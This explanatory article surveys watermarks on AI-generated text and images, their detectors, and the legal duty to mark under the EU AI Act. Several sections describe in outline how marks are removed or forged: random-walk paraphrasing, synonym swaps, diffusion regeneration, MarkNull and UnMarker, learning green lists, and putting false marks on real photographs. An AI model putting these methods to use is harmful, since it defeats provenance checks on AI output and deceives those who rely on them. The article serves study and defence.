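Favouring green words makes them more common than they would otherwise be in the model's output. The main alternative leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recalls proposing such a scheme at OpenAI in 2022. Instead of using a random number to choose between "overcast" and "grey", his scheme uses a number computed from the key and the preceding words. Someone with the key can later check whether the text's word choices match those numbers.

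SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind, makes each choice through a knockout tournament:

1. The program hashes the key and the recent tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1 for each round, or layer, of the tournament.
2. It draws a set of candidates from the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may appear many times.
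3. It pairs the candidates. A candidate with a 1 for that layer beats one with a 0, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winners meet in the next layer, where the other digits apply, until one token remains. The model writes that token.

Suppose that "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the tournament has one layer with two candidates. Half the time, both candidates are the same word and the key makes no difference. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins 75% of the time. In another context the digits may be reversed, and then it wins 25% of the time. Over many contexts each word still appears half the time, as it would without the watermark. But 62.5% of the winning words have a digit of 1, compared with 50% of words chosen without the key. The detector recomputes the digits for every token and layer and, in the simplest version, takes their mean.

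The candidates in the second layer are winners of the first, so they are more often the same word. The share of 1s there is about 60.9%, and it keeps falling in deeper layers. A mean that counts every layer equally therefore gains less and less signal from each added layer, but just as much noise. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* (ICLR 2026), Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the mean score is vulnerable to an increase in layers. They built an attack on this weakness that needs no inside access and, by their account, completely breaks the system. The proof shows a serious flaw in the mean score, but not that tournament sampling fails under every detector. A detector can reduce the problem by giving deep layers less weight.

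### Which companies mark their text

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text. Google already used SynthID in its Gemini models and, according to InfoQ (2026), released the text version as open source. Anthropic announced on 14 August that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2. The mark may be unreliable in six of the older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

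OpenAI followed on 5 October with its own method, textGrain. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it will cover eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and that developers anywhere can switch it on. The method addresses a drawback of some earlier schemes, in which the key and context completely determine the next word, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer. Li Xiang, textGrain's lead researcher, told Fan Xiaoli (樊, 2026) in an interview for the China Science Daily article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that the method limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up.

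OpenAI measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The detector caught about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but it did much worse on mathematics. Editing lowered these rates sharply. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, a university that checks 10,000 essays written without AI would flag about 100 of them. If textGrain's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text, lowering the false-alarm rate to one in 30,000 would reduce the detection rate for 200-token passages from 80% to about 20%.

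People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a correct detection. According to Anthropic, the mark shows that Claude probably helped produce a text but cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, the translation is fully marked because Claude chose every English word. Proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detectable.

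Both Anthropic and OpenAI limit who can use their text detectors. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, explains that AI companies guard detectors and keys closely because an adversary who could query a detector freely could keep editing the text until the detector stopped finding the mark. The restriction protects the watermark, but it also prevents most people accused on the basis of a watermark from running the test themselves.

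### The random-walk theorem

These editing results concern particular watermarks, and a better design might resist editing better. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without clearly lowering the quality of the text, even without knowing the key or which scheme the company uses. This rules out what the paper calls strong watermarks, but not weak ones, which need to survive only specified changes, such as a limited number of word substitutions.

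The attacker needs two tools, which the theorem treats as oracles, meaning black boxes that answer questions:

- A quality oracle grades any response to the prompt. It only has to judge quality up to the level of the watermarked model.
- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change, such as replacing a few neighbouring words. There must be a reasonable chance that each change keeps the quality, and repeated changes must be able to carry the attacker all over the set of good responses.

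The attacker starts with the watermarked text and repeatedly makes a random change, keeping it only if the grade is at least as high as the original's. This is a random walk over good responses. The attack is more flexible than paraphrasing because the result can differ in meaning from the original. A student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade, and it may make quite different points.

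The second assumption is that the walk mixes, meaning that after enough steps its position hardly depends on where it began. The probability of ending at each text then approaches a fixed value. These probabilities form the stationary distribution, which depends on the prompt and the two oracles but not on the watermark key.

The rest of the argument uses the watermark's own false-alarm guarantee. Let ε be the false-alarm rate, so that for any text chosen without regard to the key, the probability over random keys that the detector flags it is at most ε. This covers good essays that nobody has written yet, as well as existing human ones. If the attacker could draw a text from the stationary distribution, the detector would flag it with probability at most ε, since the draw would have nothing to do with the key. The original text has a lot to do with the key, which is why the walk has to run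 until it forgets its starting point. If it ends within a distance η of the stationary distribution, the detector flags the final text with probability at most

ε + η.

With both at 1%, at least 98% of attacks end with an unmarked text. Lowering ε to make the detector stricter about what it flags does not prevent this, because an even larger share of good texts is then unmarked. The company also cannot mark nearly all good texts, because an innocent person who wrote one would then probably set off the detector.

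Zhang and colleagues tried the attack against three watermarks, using text from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. A small language model replaced short stretches of the text, while GPT-3.5 or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) checked the quality. GPT-4 then compared the results with the originals, scoring +1 for a strong preference for the new text, −1 for a strong preference for the original, and 0 otherwise.

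| Watermark | Average z before | Average z after | Average GPT-4 preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list that changes with context | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| One fixed green list | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| Keyed random numbers | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

All three averages fell below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, and GPT-4 preferred the originals only slightly. These preferences cover only successful attacks, so they measure the loss in quality when an attack succeeds but not how often attacks succeed.

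### Slow walks and unreliable judges

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, a 2025 paper for the ACL computational linguistics conference, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues tested both assumptions and found that neither held in practice. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to write news articles, educational texts and stories under three watermarks: the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and two that take account of meaning to resist paraphrasing. They then altered the text in seven ways, from swapping single words, for up to 1,000 steps, to paraphrasing the whole document up to 100 times.

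Nobody can measure mixing directly, because the set of possible texts is far too large. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.1 identified the origin in 98.8% of 4,555 tests. GPT-4o identified it in all but four of the other 53, and a third model identified it in those four, so all the texts kept recognisable traces of their origin. Passing only the failures to stronger models gave the test extra chances to reach 100%, but Llama 3.1's result alone shows that the walks had not mixed.

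The data for the quality oracle were 795 human comparisons between original texts and versions with up to 20 changes. The best automated judge, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on such comparisons, reached an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds. If the judge wrongly approves bad changes, the errors accumulate over hundreds of steps and the text deteriorates, while wrongly rejecting good changes keeps the walk near its starting point.

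The attacks removed the watermark in 26.1% of cases on average. The success rate dropped to 10.5% when people checked whether the text's quality had survived, so about three in five of the apparent successes had damaged the text. To save money, the attacks used a reward model called InternLM to judge quality, although it was weaker than the best judge and had an F1 score of 69.8%. Human reviewers agreed that quality had survived in only 66% of the changes InternLM approved. An attacker who could afford a better judge might succeed more often.

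These results are good evidence against the mixing assumption at the lengths tested, but they don't invalidate the theorem. Mixing is sufficient for the attack but may not be necessary. An editor can replace every word that carried the mark and still keep an essay's topic, structure and most of its argument, so that any reader can tell where it came from. The removal rates are therefore better evidence of whether the attack works than the tracing test is. They suggest that this particular attack was unreliable in 2025, but they don't establish that watermarks are hard to remove.

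Most good texts lack the watermark, whether or not a random walk mixes, but how much effort it takes to find one is an open question. OpenAI's figures suggest that it can take very little, since its detector caught only 17% of 400-token texts after a quarter of their words were replaced with synonyms. This result is hard to compare directly with the earlier one, because OpenAI's watermark is different and the 17% figure doesn't measure how well the edited texts read. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, expects that rephrasing with a model that doesn't add a watermark would remove Claude's but could make the text worse, since an editor who doesn't know which words carry the watermark has to change many of them.

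A 10.5% success rate is less reassuring when attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, ten would have a 67% chance of producing at least one good unmarked text. But the attacker would need a detector to know which attempt had worked, so restricting access to the detector helps defend against repeated attempts.

Better models help the attacker with both tools. They judge prose more accurately and can rewrite a whole passage well in one step, which moves the text further from the original than many small changes do. Harel-Canada and colleagues' best judge was built on a model from 2024, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to the judges available now. Zhang and colleagues also offer a thought experiment. An attacker asks for a good essay whose hash falls in a narrow range, chosen so that only one good essay is likely to qualify. A model able to meet this request would have no choice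 of wording left in which to place a watermark. This argument is less practical than the random walk, because the model would have to find that one essay among an astronomical number.

Watermarks also become less useful as unmarked models improve. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that the attack is interesting only if the attacker's own tools are much weaker than the watermarked model. Anyone with an equally good unmarked model can ignore the watermarked text and generate a new one. The value of a watermark therefore depends on how far the marked models are ahead of the best unmarked ones, and on how many people will bother to use an unmarked model. Watermarks remain useful against people who paste chatbot text without thinking about detection, and Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend weak watermarks for tasks such as keeping machine text out of training data.

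### Forging the mark

Forgery, unlike removal, causes false alarms. The forger may want to make the company seem responsible for something offensive, or to discredit a writer.

MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that researchers at ETH Zürich spoofed watermarks about 80% of the time and removed them about 85% of the time. A green-list rule can be learned because it produces the same colours whenever the same few tokens recur. Without finding the key, an attacker who collects enough marked text can compare its word choices with those in ordinary text, infer roughly which words the key favours in common contexts, and forge the watermark by using those words more often.

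The false-alarm calculation is therefore invalid for forged text. Its null distribution applies only if the writer chose words without regard to the key, so a score of z = 5.7 rules out chance but not forgery. Defences against forgery and editing also conflict. Hashing a longer stretch of previous tokens makes each context rarer and the rule harder to learn, but each edit then erases more of the mark. A company that wants its watermark to survive editing has a reason to use a short stretch, which makes the rule easier to learn. A European Commission (2026) study of ways to mark text under the AI Act lists the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among its criteria for a reliable method.

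An attacker can forge some watermarked text without learning the watermark. Because a robust watermark survives small edits, the attacker can insert a false sentence into a harmless watermarked answer and keep most of the mark. No statistical watermark that tolerates editing can prevent this unless it also checks what the text means.

### Watermarks from pseudorandom codes

Cryptographers have designed watermarks that reveal no statistical pattern for an adversary to learn. They call a watermark undetectable if nobody without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked text using a practical amount of computation. Many of these schemes use a pseudorandom code. In the definition from *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026), an encoder uses a key to turn a message into a string of bits that looks random to anyone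 without the key, and a decoder recovers the message as long as no more than a set number of bits have changed.

To hide the string in text, the program represents each token as bits and lets the code influence each one. Suppose the model would choose 1 with probability p, where p is at most ½. If the code bit is 0, the program writes 0. If it is 1, the program writes 1 with probability 2p and 0 otherwise. Since the code bits look like fair coin tosses, the program still writes 1 with probability p, as it would without the watermark. The written bit matches the code bit with probability ½ + p, so they always match when 0 and 1 are equally likely (p = 0.5) and match 60% of the time when p = 0.1. The code can correct the mismatches if enough other bits are unpredictable.

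If the underlying cryptography is secure, this scheme gives two guarantees that green lists lack. No practical test could find a loss in text quality caused by the watermark, since such a test would also detect the watermark. A forger who compares word frequencies in marked and unmarked text will also find no difference to learn from. The mark survives a limited number of bit changes because the decoder tolerates some errors.

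None of this proves that the mark survives a motivated adversary. A paraphrase can change far more bits than the code tolerates, and the random-walk theorem applies to these schemes too. Lee and Chang, who work on images, stress that undetectability does not make a watermark hard to remove, because an attacker who has a marked item can try to destroy the mark without first detecting it. They also show that attackers with access to a detector can break a defence whose security proof assumed they had none, and they expect public detectors to become normal.

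Another design hides a digital signature in the text. Zhang and colleagues mention a scheme that does this by rejection sampling, in which the program generates candidates until one encodes the next part of the signature. Anyone with the public key can check for the signature, including a writer accused of using AI, and the scheme is nearly sound against forgery. It gives no comparable protection against removal, and because the test is public, an attacker can keep editing the text until the test no longer detects the watermark.

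All these methods also assume that the company controls the program that generates the text. If the company releases the model for download, users can run it without the watermarking step. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues therefore place the mark in the model's parameters, where it affects everything the model writes. They prove that an attacker cannot remove the mark without damaging the model, but the proof assumes that the attacker's knowledge is limited, and it does not cover someone who knows enough about good writing to repair the damage.

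## Watermarks in AI-generated images

An image watermark can be hidden in the pixel values, while a language model can hide one only in its choice of words. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers, and people don't notice if most of them change slightly. A company can therefore add a watermark after the image is finished, using a separate program that works with any image generator. In most recent systems that program is a pair of trained neural networks, so the watermark is a learned verifier, unlike a text watermark that is checked by counting green words.

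### Training a mark to survive edits

The first network, the encoder, takes a picture and a message, such as a code for the company that made the picture, and returns a picture that looks the same. The second, the decoder, takes any picture and returns a score for whether it is marked and its best reading of the message. Designers train the two together. In each round, the encoder marks a picture, a program randomly crops, compresses or otherwise edits it, and the decoder checks the result for the mark. Designers also train the decoder on unmarked pictures. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to produce patterns that survive the edits, and the decoder learns to read them.

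Google DeepMind's SynthID-Image follows this design. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, write the training problem for detection as minimising

E[ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)], with d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ an edit drawn at random from the designers' list. E is the average over pictures and edits. The function ℓ penalises wrong answers, with misses in the first term and false alarms in the second. The condition keeps the visible difference d between the original and the marked picture below a limit ε.

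Gowal and colleagues tested a watermark that Google offers to partners, which hides 136 bits in a picture, against 30 edits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, its detector found 99.98% of marked pictures after edits of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe version of each edit. Detection rates for seven rival watermarks ranged from 66% to 91% at random strength.

The false-alarm rate is harder to establish than for text. Gowal and colleagues note that the decoder's readings of unmarked pictures usually don't behave like coin tosses, so they recommend measuring the rate rather than calculating it. The company scores n unmarked pictures in advance, and the p-value of a new picture is 1 plus the number of those that scored at least as high, divided by n + 1. With 9,999 reference pictures, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000. Because the null distribution comes from the reference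 pictures, it holds only for pictures like them.

Google had marked over 100 billion images and videos with SynthID by 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. OpenAI announced that day that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. NVIDIA, Kakao and ElevenLabs have also adopted it, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists Apple among the partners. Google released its detector worldwide on 7 October, and Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that it will cover Apple's models "soon".

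### Edits outside the list

Training corrects only the failures that occur during training, so a watermark can be very robust to one kind of edit and fragile under another. In Google's comparison, the rival watermark StegaStamp had a detection rate of 100% after researchers added noise to the images, but about 25% after spatial edits such as rotations, at the same false-alarm setting. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that a centre crop of 0.7% destroys VINE, a watermark that holds up well against image-generating models. Cropping probably shifts the pattern slightly from where the decoder was trained to detect it.

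Designers can fix such a failure by adding the edit to the list. Google's team compiled its list exhaustively, including flips and small rotations that earlier tests had left out, which helps explain SynthID's scores. But the formula above averages over random edits from the list, while a motivated adversary looks for the most damaging change that leaves the picture usable. The 99.72% figure doesn't measure that worst case either, because it covers the same 30 edits at full strength.

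Gowal and colleagues describe training against the worst case as "largely unsolved" and aim instead to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. Training against a known attack does not always help. Pleimling and colleagues studied faint signals that protect pictures from misuse, including watermarks, and removed many of them with ordinary image-editing models. They then trained two protection schemes against one of these models, which could still remove the resulting signals.

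### Why regeneration erases faint marks

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to recover clean images from noisy ones. In a regeneration attack, the attacker adds enough random noise to obscure the faint watermark but not the main shapes, then uses a generator that adds no watermark to restore the detail. The generator can fill in textures such as fur and brickwork because it has learned what they usually look like, but nothing in its training would lead it to restore a pattern that only the watermark's decoder can read.

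Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, turned this intuition into a theorem, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. Let Δ be the total size of the changes that the mark makes to the pixels, and σ the strength of the noise. Generators usually work on a compressed version of a picture, so let L be the most that compression can stretch the mark. For any detector with false-alarm rate ε₁, the miss rate after the attack is at least

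Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − ε₁) − LΔ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a false-alarm rate of 1%. If σ is half of LΔ, no detector can catch more than 37% of the treated pictures. If the two are equal, the limit is 9%, and if σ is twice as large, it is about 3%.

The proof treats the noisy marked picture and the noisy unmarked one as random draws from two bell curves whose centres are at most LΔ apart. When the curves overlap heavily, no test can reliably tell which one a draw came from, and no later processing can restore the lost information. The result therefore covers detectors that use a secret key and watermarks not yet invented. A second theorem shows that a generator that restores noisy unmarked pictures well will also restore marked ones well, with a somewhat higher chance of failure.

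Under Zhao and colleagues' theorem, removing a larger watermark takes more noise, which destroys more of the image's detail. In tests on 500 photographs and 500 generated pictures, the attacks removed three of four watermarks more than 99% of the time, with detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only a diffusion model with a lot of noise removed the fourth, StegaStamp, but that watermark itself visibly blurred the pictures. The theorem therefore rules out only watermarks that are both very faint and durable. The random-walk theorem for text isn't limited to faint watermarks, but it requires stronger assumptions about the attacker's tools.

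One way around the theorem is to mark the picture's content instead of its surface. A diffusion model starts each picture from random noise, and a company can hide its signal in that noise. The signal then affects the composition, such as where a tree stands, so the marked picture may differ from an unmarked one by a very large Δ. Zhao and colleagues found that one mark of this type withstood their attack. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, a 2025 survey, describes a later attack that regenerates the picture from fresh noise, which doesn't contain the signal.

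### Attacks that never consult the detector

UnMarker, a watermark-removal tool from the University of Waterloo, exploits the fact that any watermark has to be invisible and also survive cropping and shrinking. Its inventors argue that these requirements force the watermark into the image's spatial frequencies, meaning the way brightness varies across the image. UnMarker looks for unusual frequencies and disturbs them, without knowing whether the image has a watermark or which one it is. The university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says that the tool can remove any image watermark, but it reports a success rate of "more than 50 per cent" on watermarks that include SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature.

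UnMarker did less well when Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) later retested it in *MARKNULL*. They measured bit accuracy, the share of a hidden message that the decoder reads correctly, for which guessing gives 50%. After the attack, average bit accuracy across eight watermarks was still 91.81%. UnMarker also took over 700 seconds per picture on a powerful graphics processor.

In May 2026, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein showed in *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* that one watermark can erase another. A watermark encoder and an attacker both look for a small, invisible change that makes a decoder respond in a certain way. The experiments covered eight watermarks as victims and six as attackers on two sets of pictures, for 96 combinations. Three victims (StegaStamp, Pixel Seal and Video Seal) lost nearly all their detectability, at a 1% false-alarm rate, when a second watermark of the same type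 was added. Marking a picture twice in this way did less than half the visible damage of the strongest regeneration attacks in the comparison. A different watermark defeated the two victims that hide their signal during generation, and it did far less damage than regeneration with a diffusion model.

The method does not work against every watermark. Detection rates for two of the eight victim watermarks, ZoDiac and RoSteALS, never fell below 50% under any single attacking mark, and results for a third were mixed. The study did not include SynthID, whose encoder is not public. An attacker would also have to know which mark a picture carries, but Bulychev and colleagues trained a classifier that identified it with 88–95% accuracy.

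MarkNull, published in August 2026, targets watermarks hidden in the starting noise as well as those on the surface. It exploits the fact that a finished picture, in compressed form, stays slightly correlated with its starting noise. MarkNull uses a public image model to estimate that noise, then adjusts the compressed picture until the correlation disappears, while a penalty keeps the visible result close to the original. It needs no access to the watermark or its detector. Passing the picture through the public model also removes much of any surface mark.

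The MarkNull attack cut average bit accuracy from 99.81% to 53.14% across eight watermarks, with 100 pictures tested for each. It also cut the detection rate of a ninth watermark, which carries no message, from 100% to 43% at a 1% false-alarm rate. A faster version of the attack takes half a second per picture.

The 53% average bit accuracy overstates how completely the attack removed the watermarks. Two watermarks ended up near 42%, which offsets others at 60% or above. Cao and colleagues point out in another experiment that a score well below 50% means the bits are inverted, and a defender can flip them back. VINE's bit accuracy was still 65% after the attack. If the readings behaved like coin tosses, a 100-bit message would have 65 or more correct bits less than once in 500 tries, so a detector could still flag many such images. The attack severely damages the watermarks, but bit accuracy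 alone doesn't show how often a detector would still find them.

### Whether anyone has broken SynthID

Cao and colleagues also tried nine attacks on SynthID itself, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. They had no copy of the decoder, so they checked the results through Google's Gemini app. Eight of the attacks, including UnMarker and both versions of MarkNull, removed the mark from every picture. The ninth, a simple form of regeneration, removed it from none.

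Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, and the pictures all came from one generator, so the test can't give a precise rate. It is still strong evidence that removal is possible without inside access. SynthID failed against eight of the nine attacks. The one it withstood used a weak regeneration model, a type of attack that its designers, Gowal and colleagues, had specifically checked it against during development.

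Other claims are less well documented. By May 2026 several hobbyists had said that they could strip SynthID marks, but Google contended that none of their methods worked, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia*. Lee and Chang describe one popular open-source program as an approximation of the SynthID detector. If it is accurate, attackers can practise on their own computers without sending Google any queries. Cao and colleagues tested other methods, so their result does not settle whether the hobbyists were right, but it makes it hard to claim that nobody can remove the mark.

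A weakness in the encoder would also be difficult to repair. Google can update its decoder, but it can't change the marks in pictures already online. Because several large companies now share one system, an attack that works on one company's pictures may well work on the others'.

### False marks on real photographs

Attackers can remove a watermark so that a generated image passes as unmarked. They can also forge a watermark on a real photograph so that a detector labels it AI-generated, which could be more harmful in a dispute over evidence. For example, a politician caught on camera could have someone add an AI watermark to the photograph, then cite the detector's result to claim that it is fake.

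The encoder for a surface mark accepts any image, so the mark is not limited to generated pictures. Bulychev and colleagues included ordinary photographs in their tests, and when they put one type of mark over another, the decoder read the new message perfectly. Anyone with a public encoder can therefore mark a real photograph. Their results also suggest that whoever marks a picture last can claim to be its source.

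Forging a mark is harder when the company keeps its encoder private. Gowal and colleagues consider forgers who calculate small pixel changes that make the decoder detect a mark, as in an adversarial example, and others who copy the pattern from a marked picture onto an unmarked one. They train SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture it is added to, so that a copied pattern should not fit a different picture. They also suggest storing compact fingerprints of all generated pictures and accepting a mark only if the picture matches one of them. That would stop most forgeries on photographs that the company never produced. The fingerprints take up storage, though, and a larger database produces more accidental matches.

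None of the published detection rates measures resistance to forgery. As with text, the false-alarm rate covers only images that nobody has altered to trigger the detector.

### Signed metadata

Digital signatures protect against forgery much better than watermarks do. Under the industry standard C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), a file carries a statement of where the picture came from, how it was made or edited, and who vouches for this. The issuer signs the statement together with a fingerprint of the picture, so verification fails if anyone alters the statement or moves it to another picture. The signature shows only who made the statement, so readers still have to trust the issuer to tell the truth.

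A C2PA statement of a picture's origin can be lost because it is attached to the picture rather than embedded in the image itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the ways this happens. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin therefore needs no skill to remove the statement. OpenAI has attached C2PA statements to pictures since 2024, and it added SynthID for this reason, as a second signal that can survive a screenshot.

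An image's C2PA statement and its watermark can disagree. For example, a sample result in OpenAI's developer documentation shows a trusted C2PA statement but no detectable watermark. OpenAI's public checker rightly draws no conclusion when it finds neither signal, because the picture may be real, may have lost its marks or may come from a generator that never added any. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that the coalition has more than 6,000 members and affiliates, but that many image tools have little incentive to take part.

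A valid signature is therefore good evidence for what the issuer says, but its absence is evidence of almost nothing. Signatures are more useful to a news agency that wants to vouch for its own photographs than to a platform that wants to catch other people's fakes.

### A security proof for public detectors

Companies keep their text detectors mostly private, but anyone can now check an image. OpenAI opened its checker to automated queries on 31 July 2026. Public access lets people verify pictures, but it also lets attackers check whether they have succeeded.

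Lee and Chang's watermarking scheme hides a pseudorandom code in the starting noise of a diffusion model. In one version of Stable Diffusion, this noise consists of 16,384 numbers, and each bit of the code sets the sign of one number. Because the code looks random, so does the noise. To check a picture, the detector runs the generator approximately backwards to estimate the starting noise, then reads the signs.

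An attacker who recovers the noise in the same way can see which direction to push each number to flip its sign. An earlier defence hid those directions by applying a secret rotation to the whole list of numbers. But it used the same rotation for every picture, and Lee and Chang showed that an attacker could work it out from enough of the detector's answers and so expose every marked picture. Their scheme adds a fresh rotation for each picture. A random value hidden in the noise determines that rotation, and a long-term secret protects the value. The detector uses the secret to recover the value and rebuild the rotation. An attacker who has studied a thousand other pictures still doesn't know which way to push the numbers in a new one.

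They prove that no practical attacker who may change the starting noise by an amount σ has a noticeably better chance of removing the mark than somebody who adds purely random noise of size √2·σ. They also show that the factor √2 can't be improved. The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The underlying cryptography is secure and the keys stay secret.
- The attacker sends all queries in one batch, before receiving the picture to attack. Someone who edits a picture, checks it and edits again is outside the theorem.
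- The change to the starting noise stays within the limit σ.

Lee and Chang defend the second condition on practical grounds, because companies limit how fast each account can send queries, and a batch is easier to spread over many accounts. Such a limit would hardly hinder a patient attacker with one valuable picture.

The third condition matters more. An edit that people would barely notice may correspond to a large change in the starting noise. MarkNull exploits this, and it reduced an earlier watermark based on the same kind of code from 100% bit accuracy to 51% without querying a detector. Lee and Chang report that their scheme withstands common edits and several removal attacks, but their proof can't exclude an attack like MarkNull. The proof shows that what an attacker learns from the detector is of little help, but it leaves open how much an attacker can do without that knowledge.

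### The legal duty to mark

The EU has made marking compulsory despite these weaknesses. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Under a separate duty, those who use AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for evidently artistic or satirical work.

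A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Google signed it on 24 July 2026, and Massin presents C2PA and SynthID as part of Google's approach.

Under the feasibility clause, a company does not break the law merely because a skilled attacker can remove its mark. The robustness required will depend on what the best available methods can do, and tests such as Cao and colleagues' provide evidence of that. The Act's deepfake duty also does not cover people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and motivated adversaries are likely to be among them.

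## Detectors of AI-written text

A watermark detector can recognise only text that a cooperating company has marked. Schools, publishers and websites also want to recognise unmarked AI-written text, so they use detectors that look for models' natural habits of wording. Designers can calculate a text watermark's false-alarm rate in advance because a key determines the watermark. No key determines these habits, so designers have to measure the false-alarm rate on samples of human writing.

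### Trained classifiers and predictability tests

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples. In 2019, OpenAI released one for text from its model GPT-2, made by fine-tuning a small language model, RoBERTa, on human and GPT-2 text. Later detectors were trained on harder examples. RADAR, from 2023, trains a detector and a paraphrasing model against each other, so the detector learns from reworded machine text. The company behind Pangram, a commercial detector, searches for human texts that the detector misclassifies and trains it on more texts like them.

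Other detectors test how predictable a text is. They run it through a language model, record the probability of each token given the ones before it, and usually summarize these probabilities as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens. People choose unlikely tokens more often than chatbots do, so low perplexity suggests machine text. These tests need no labelled examples, but they are still learned verifiers because they rely on a measured difference between how models and people write.

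*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2025) explains that raw perplexity misleads when the prompt is unusual. A chatbot asked for a strange story writes strange text, which is improbable under a model that has not been given the request. Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related models to compare how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model. An odd topic raises both numbers. DetectGPT instead changes a few words and measures how far the text's probability falls. A model's own text tends to be near a peak in probability, so most changes make it less likely.

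The first detectors of the ChatGPT era were poor. OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023 and withdrew it that July for low accuracy. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) had found in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* that it caught only 30.0% of text from GPT-3.5 at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 15.6% after a paraphrasing model reworded the text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, caught under 15% of unaltered machine text in the same tests. Its June 2026 version did much better in a test by the research group Epoch AI, missing 2 of 297 passages that recent chatbots had written from simple prompts and falsely flagging none of 495 human passages.

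### A limit set by overlap

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, March 2023) proved a limit that applies to every possible detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of texts, compare the probability that a human-written text is in the set with the probability that a machine-written text is. TV is the largest difference between these probabilities for any set. It is 0 if people and the model write every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

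A detector with a fixed threshold flags some collection of texts. Its detection rate is the probability that machine text falls in that collection, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that human text does. By the definition of TV,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV,

and the detection rate also cannot exceed 1. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate. The highest curve that the inequality allows starts at TV, climbs in a straight line and reaches 1 when the false-alarm rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

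AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC is at most 0.68, and a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most 21% of machine text. Catching 90% at that false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

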